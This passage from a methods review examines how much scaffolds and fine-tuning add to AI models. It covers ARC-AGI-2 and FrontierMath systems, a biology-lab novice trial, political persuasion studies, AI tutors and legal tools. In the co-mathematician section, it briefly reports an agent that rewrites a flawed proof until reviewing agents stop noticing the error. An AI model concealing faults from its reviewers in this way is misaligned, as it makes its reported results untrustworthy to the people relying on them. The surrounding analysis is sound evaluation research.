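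### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

The Provider Adapter harness raised the score and lowered the cost, whereas systems that gain accuracy by making many attempts usually raise the cost. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built for the previous version of the benchmark. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and may submit two answers.

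The system generates up to 29 candidate answers, some from a text version of the puzzle, some from an image of it and some from a program it writes. If the early candidates agree, it stops there. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 read all the candidates and their reasoning, and each copy picks two answers. The system submits the two with the most support. ARC Prize verified a score of 72.9% on its non-public tasks, at $38.99 per task.

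There is no single base model to subtract. Up to 21 of the candidates come from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. The models and systems on the leaderboard at the time included:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (high effort) | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's system built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
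| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land stresses his system's 18.7-point lead over GPT-5.2 Pro and lists the 54.0% as a standalone result for Gemini 3 Pro, although the leaderboard credits it to the company Poetiq's refinement system. GPT-5.2 is the more natural baseline because it supplied most of the candidates and all of the judges. Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 at about 20 times the cost, or roughly $185 for each additional task solved. Spending more does not guarantee such a gain, since GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher.

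Land's analysis covers the public tasks, which contain 167 puzzles because some tasks have more than one. Submitting the two most common candidates for each puzzle would have solved 120, or 72%. At least one candidate was right on 144 puzzles, and the judges' choices recovered 7 of the 24 that voting had missed, or about 29%. A judge solved one more by assembling an answer from several wrong ones. Most of the gain over GPT-5.2 therefore seems to come from having many varied candidates, though the comparison is rough because GPT-5.2's 52.9% comes from the non-public tasks.

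The verified score is the better guide because Land tuned the system on those public tasks, where it scored 76.1%. The runs also differed in that a privacy setting in the verified run prevented the model from running and correcting its programs. The public run cost $19.69 per task, and failed requests to OpenAI's servers probably explain much of the difference in cost between the two runs. Land did not test the system with each component removed, because every full run cost about $2,400. He expects the system's advantage over single models to shrink as those models improve.

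### Google's AI co-mathematician

In May 2026, Google reported a larger gain on harder problems. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a workspace in which a coordinating agent divides a mathematical project among other agents that search the literature, write and run programs, attempt proofs and review one another's work. The system uses commercially available Gemini models without special training.

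A system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) in FrontierMath Tier 4, which professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. Gemini 3.1 Pro itself had scored 19%, or about nine problems. Epoch AI entered the problems into the system and collected the answers, and the system's developers saw neither.

The 29-point gain is too large to be chance. The system failed on only two problems that any earlier system had solved, so it lost at most two of the nine that Gemini solved. Even if it lost both, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points.

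The source of the gain is less certain. Epoch AI had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in its own harness, with a Python interpreter and a strict token limit. The co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. Some of its agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate system that reasons at greater length, so organisation alone does not explain its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zheng and colleagues published no cost for either system. They expect theirs to cost more than previously tested systems, and compare its number of model and tool calls per problem to that of a long session of AI-assisted programming.

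They also tested the system on 100 research problems of their own, where it clearly beat single calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think. In one problem about tilings, the system turned the question into a logic puzzle that existing software could solve, while the other two attempted a far harder theoretical proof. In another, it looked up the exact conditions of a theorem that the others had misapplied. The tools and stored files helped in these examples, but the team did not remove them one at a time to measure how much each contributed.

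The design also creates new ways to fail. An agent that can't repair a flawed proof sometimes rewrites it until the reviewing agents no longer notice the error. At other times, the agents never agree, and their arguments get worse with each round.

### How much one reported case can establish

A single verified run is enough to show that a score is achievable. Epoch AI's test showed that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro could score above 19% on Tier 4. This holds even if the builders chose their best design and the baseline was weak, because the claim is only about what one system did.

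ARC Prize and Epoch AI tested Land's system and the co-mathematician on problems the builders had not seen. By contrast, Strands Agents, which develops software for building agents, tested its own harness with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 and reported 99.95%, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. The Provider Adapter results make a large gain plausible, but anyone can practise on the benchmark's public games, so a developer's own result can't replace an independent run on the private ones.

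A benchmark operator can verify a system's score without verifying the gain. Confirming the 72.9% score, for example, does not show what GPT-5.2 would have scored with the same budget or which component helped. Of the cases here, ARC Prize's test of Astra comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the harness changed while the model, games and effort setting stayed the same. However, the test covered only one model on one kind of task, and OpenAI designed the features that the Provider Adapter uses.

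Reported cases are also a selected sample. Suppose ten teams build equally good systems, their measured scores vary independently with a standard error of 4 points, and only the highest score is published. On average, that score will be about 6 points too high. Land's report is unusual in describing what failed. The failures included fixed reasoning templates and repeated refinement of one answer, which both made the candidates less varied and lowered the score.

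One successful attempt can prove that a gain is possible, but a worst-case study needs stronger evidence because it concludes that outsiders could not achieve a larger gain. OpenAI's small gain in cybersecurity shows only that the methods it tried added little at the time. The study gives an upper bound on what outsiders could do only if it meets Redwood Research's conditions, chiefly that the testers match the likely attackers in skill and resources.

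## Trials in which people use the base and the augmented system

In the tests described so far, a system worked alone and a program, judge or benchmark operator scored the result. Most people who use a model decide what to ask, which answers to believe and when to give up, and these decisions can shrink or reverse a gain that a benchmark shows.

### How a gain can fail to reach users

Suppose an addition raises a model's accuracy on a set of tasks from 60% to 80%, and a user consults the model on half of the tasks and corrects half of its errors. On those tasks, the user is right 80% of the time with the base model (60% plus half of the other 40%) and 90% of the time with the augmented system. The addition therefore raises the user's accuracy by 10 points on those tasks and 5 points overall, a quarter of the benchmark gain. A user who consults the model equally often but never notices an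 error gains 10 points overall.

A user who asks the wrong questions may gain nothing from an AI system. Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, who studies AI tutors, argues in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that students often don't know what to ask, so a tool that only answers their questions can't help them much.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between models' benchmark scores and how much they helped novices in the laboratory. Leading models already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,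 without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

The models still seem to have helped with parts of the work. On cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. After seeing the results, the team added an analysis of all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

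Some of the difficulty came from the models and some from how people used them. In the task on joining pieces of DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. About 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, although much of the work required judging things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. OpenAI raised gpt-oss's scores on biology tests by fine-tuning it, but these gains may therefore overstate how much the fine-tuning would help a novice in a laboratory.

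This trial measures the effect of access to AI, not the effect of fine-tuning or scaffolding, because it did not compare people using a plain model with people using an augmented one. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of what happens when people build further scaffolding and tools on top of the models.

### Why three groups are better than two

To isolate an addition, researchers need to assign people at random to at least two groups, one using the base model and one using the augmented system. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results can be put down to the addition, apart from chance. A group without AI shows how much the whole system helps. Suppose the mean scores on some piece of work are:

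| No AI | Base model | Augmented system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 64 |

The base model accounts for 10 points of the 14-point total uplift, and the addition accounts for the other 4, or 29%. A trial with only an augmented-system group and a no-AI group would also show an uplift of 14 points, and a reader might credit all of it to the addition.

The smaller effect is also much harder to detect, so a trial large enough to show that an AI system helps may be far too small to show that its scaffold does. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 32 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 392 per group for a 4-point difference, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

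Trials need more people when success is rare. If 5% of novices complete a laboratory sequence with a plain model, a trial would need about 430 people per group to reliably detect an addition that doubles this to 10%. Hong and colleagues had 77 people in the group with models, and each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They also counted the steps each person completed, which gives more information than counting only finished sequences.

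The two AI groups should have the same underlying model, instructions and time. This takes care in a long trial, because new models may come out before it ends. Participants in the laboratory trial received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out, in the seventh and eighth weeks. Such updates suit a trial that measures the effect of access to current AI, but in a trial that measures the effect of fine-tuning or scaffolding, updating only one group would spoil the comparison.

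### Why separate trials cannot be subtracted

If one team compares the base model with no AI and another compares the augmented system with no AI, subtracting one uplift from the other can misstate the effect of the addition when the two trials recruit different kinds of people. Suppose people in the first trial score 50 without AI and 60 with the base model, an uplift of 10. The second trial recruits more experienced people, who score 66 without AI and 74 with the augmented system, an uplift of 8. Subtracting would imply that the addition lowers scores by 2 points. But if the experienced people would have scored 70 with the base model, the addition raised their scores by 4 points, the same as in the example above.

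Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) show in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* how large the error can be. They wanted to compare chatbots with a campaign advert opposing a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used the advert's effect from an earlier trial in a nearly identical setting, where it had shifted opinion by 9.7 percentage points.

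The two groups of participants differed only slightly in ten characteristics of the kind surveys usually record. Yet when the team reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, the advert's estimated effect fell from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots had shifted opinion by 13.6 points on average, so the adjustment raised their lead over the advert from 3.9 points to 7.7. Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that both trials measured, and would not remove differences in the date, the task or the scoring.

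### Several additions in one persuasion trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing several additions on the same outcome. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which one of 19 models tried to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers assigned the models, additions and prompts at random.

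Hackenburg and colleagues tested two open models, the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, with each of two additions, with both, and with neither. The first addition was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations chose the one it predicted would persuade the person most. They call both methods post-training, but the second doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies and works like the selection step in SWE-Master, the software-repair agent.

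Choosing among replies added 2.32 points, while the supervised fine-tuning added 0.26, which was not significant. There was no significant interaction between them. The accepted manuscript of the study, which Hackenburg and colleagues later published in *Science*, also gives the effect without each addition:

| Addition | Opinion change without it, in points | Added points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
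| Choosing among replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Choosing among replies, developers' own models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Ten times more training compute | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |

The study's best-known figure, that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, is a maximum, and the averages in the table are much lower. The selection method helped little with models that OpenAI and xAI had already fine-tuned extensively, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. For the open models with selection, the total effect was about 9.6 points, roughly a quarter of which came from selection.

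These results can also be used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain measured on people. Among the open models that the team had fine-tuned for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 points. At that rate, the 2.32 points from choosing among replies are equivalent to about 19 times more training compute. The 95% interval for the rate, 1.42 to 2.25 points, gives a range of 11 to 43 times, which does not include uncertainty in the 2.32 points.

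With the selection method, the 8-billion-weight Llama rose from about 6 points to 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the augmented system was not small, because its reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and it wrote 12 replies for each one the listener saw. The trial therefore shows that the whole system is persuasive without showing that it could run on a laptop.

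The largest difference between two models of supposedly equal size was 3.5 points, between the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025. That is more than the 3.2 points that the team's curve predicts from 100 times more compute. The comparison doesn't show which of OpenAI's changes caused the difference.

Gains in persuasiveness also came with losses in accuracy, which an evaluator who recorded only changes in opinion would have missed. In the open models, choosing among replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning, which had not made them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

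### The same prompt with newer models

The prompt to use facts and evidence is the simplest of these additions, and Chen and colleagues tested its exact wording again with seven newer models. In August and November 2025, they assigned people to a model and to either this prompt or a plain request to persuade. The effects, in percentage points compared with a placebo group that had no conversation, were:

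| Model | Plain prompt | Facts and evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

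Averaged over the models, the prompt made no clear difference. But it seriously hurt GPT-5, which was the most persuasive of the four November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with this one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The evidence for the harm to GPT is stronger, because the effect is large and appeared in both studies. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty. In August they were under 1 point, and each estimate had a standard error of more than 1 point.

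The team had language models rate nearly 4,800 conversations to find out why. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 urged people to act unusually often, for example by signing a petition. Such appeals were associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. The added instruction may therefore have steered GPT-5 away from an effective tactic. Chen and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and that a model may make such appeals mainly to people it has already persuaded.

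Hackenburg and colleagues had found the opposite, that prompts that led to more factual claims also persuaded more. The two projects differed in their models, their countries' political issues and their outcome scales, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. A prompt's gain with one generation of models is evidently a poor guide to its gain with the next.

### A tutor in practice and in the exam

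A conversation and its effect on opinion happen together. In education, the system may help during practice and then be absent when it matters. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with all three groups. Nearly a thousand high school students practised mathematics with no AI, with an interface like ordinary ChatGPT (GPT Base), or with a tutoring version (GPT Tutor). Both tools used GPT-4. Afterwards, the students took an exam without any AI. With the score of the group without AI set to 100, the results were:

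| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor | Effect of the base model | Effect of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 100 | 148 | 227 | +48 | +79 |
| Exam | 100 | 83 | about 100 | −17 | about +17 |

The addition accounted for more than half of the total uplift during practice, but on the exam it only offset the harm from the base model. Bastani and colleagues attribute this harm to students relying on GPT Base for answers instead of working through the problems.

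A trial with any two of the three groups would have given a misleading impression of the exam results. If it had compared GPT Tutor with no AI, it would have found no effect, and a reader might have dismissed the tutoring design as useless. If it had compared GPT Tutor with GPT Base, it would have favoured the tutor, and a school might have bought it without learning that students did as well with their notes and textbook. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, reports exam effects of −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor. It also reports that the trial randomised clusters of students, which makes the results less certain than if the same number of students had been assigned individually.

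GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways at once. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, it included input from teachers and gave hints in place of direct answers. Bastani and colleagues also supplied it with the correct solutions. The solutions would have prevented many of GPT-4's mistakes and could explain much of the gain during practice, while the hints seem more likely to have protected learning. A fourth group, using GPT Base with the solutions but no instruction to withhold them, could have separated the effect of the solutions from that of the hints.

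A much larger trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The tools included practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview, and coaches that asked questions. The team randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. On exams taken without AI, classes that started immediately scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the delayed classes (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59).

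Li and colleagues contrast this with the negative results of earlier trials and attribute the difference to the instructors' control over the design, though their trial had no group with a plain chatbot. Subtracting the −0.19 for GPT Base from their 0.32 would give tailoring an effect of 0.51 standard deviations, but that would compare term-long university courses with short practice sessions at a high school, and the trials used different models. GPT Tutor also had teachers' input but left exam results unchanged, so involving teachers is not enough by itself to produce a gain.

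The control group is also harder to interpret than the one in Bastani and colleagues' trial. By 2025, students in the delayed classes could presumably use public chatbots for their coursework. If many did, the 0.32 partly measures what a tailored tool adds to ordinary AI use, which is closer to the effect of augmenting a base system. If few did, it measures the total uplift.

Users' opinions alone would not have shown whether the tools helped. In the classes with AI tools, students who thought the tools had improved the course outnumbered those who thought the opposite by 16 to 1. But ordinary course evaluations, which students in the delayed classes also filled in, showed no significant change.

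### Two legal tools with different foundations

Some trials have two AI groups but still can't isolate the effect of an addition. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) compared legal work done with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with reasoning training, and with Vincent AI, a commercial product from vLex. Vincent AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up legal sources and gives them to a language model before the model answers.

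Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, describes a trial in which 127 law students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, and the researchers randomised which tasks each student did under which condition. This gives about 254 pieces of work per condition. Because every student worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between students largely cancel out. However, students may carry habits learned with one tool into the next task.

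Both o1-preview and Vincent improved the quality of the work. Best of AI, a news aggregator, reports productivity gains of 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent, depending on the task, so the ranges mostly overlap. vLex reports in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent invented far fewer facts than o1-preview, and fewer than students working without AI. vLex sells Vincent and so has an interest in that result, but a tool that supplies real sources would be expected to invent fewer facts.

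Each tool's lead over no AI is a valid estimate of its total uplift. But o1-preview and Vincent differ in reasoning training, prompts and interface as well as retrieval, so the difference between their results does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* quotes the study's suggestion that combining retrieval with reasoning models could give "synergistic improvements", which implies that Vincent did not already run on a reasoning model.

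Testing that suggestion would take four AI conditions: a plain model and a version with reasoning training, each with and without retrieval. If reasoning training helped the model make better use of the sources, retrieval would add more to the reasoning version than to the plain one. It could add less if the reasoning version already avoided the errors that retrieval prevents.

### Whether some users gain more

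An average can hide a large gain for some people and none for others. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of model access on cell culture depended on participants' nonverbal reasoning, previous biology experience, previous experience with language models, or use of YouTube. None of the four tests was significant.

In their results, the estimated odds ratios linking better nonverbal reasoning to success were nearly the same in the internet group (1.95) and the group with models (1.84), and a direct test for a difference between the groups gave p = 0.90. However, the association was statistically significant in the internet group (p = 0.020) and not in the group with models (p = 0.075), which could mislead a reader into concluding that AI makes reasoning ability matter less.

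The lack of significant differences doesn't show that everyone benefits equally. When half the participants are experienced, the difference between the two groups' gains has twice the standard error of the average gain. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain therefore requires about four times as many people, and this trial was barely large enough to detect the average gain on cell culture. The tests also concern access to AI, so they don't show who would gain from an added tool or scaffold.

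Comparing heavy and light users of the same tool gives even weaker evidence, because people choose how much to use it. Participants in the laboratory trial who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Heavier use might have helped, but participants who were stuck might also have asked more questions, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

Differences between tasks need the same caution. In the laboratory trial, people chose which tasks to attempt and had to finish some before starting others, so those who reached the later tasks were a selected group. Chen and colleagues found that models changed opinions more when arguing for a higher minimum wage or for tuition benefits for immigrants than when arguing against them, but the listeners also differed, because each person heard arguments against their own view. Li and colleagues had exam results from only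 44 class-terms during the experiment, too few to tell which of the 33 types of AI tool worked, or in which courses.
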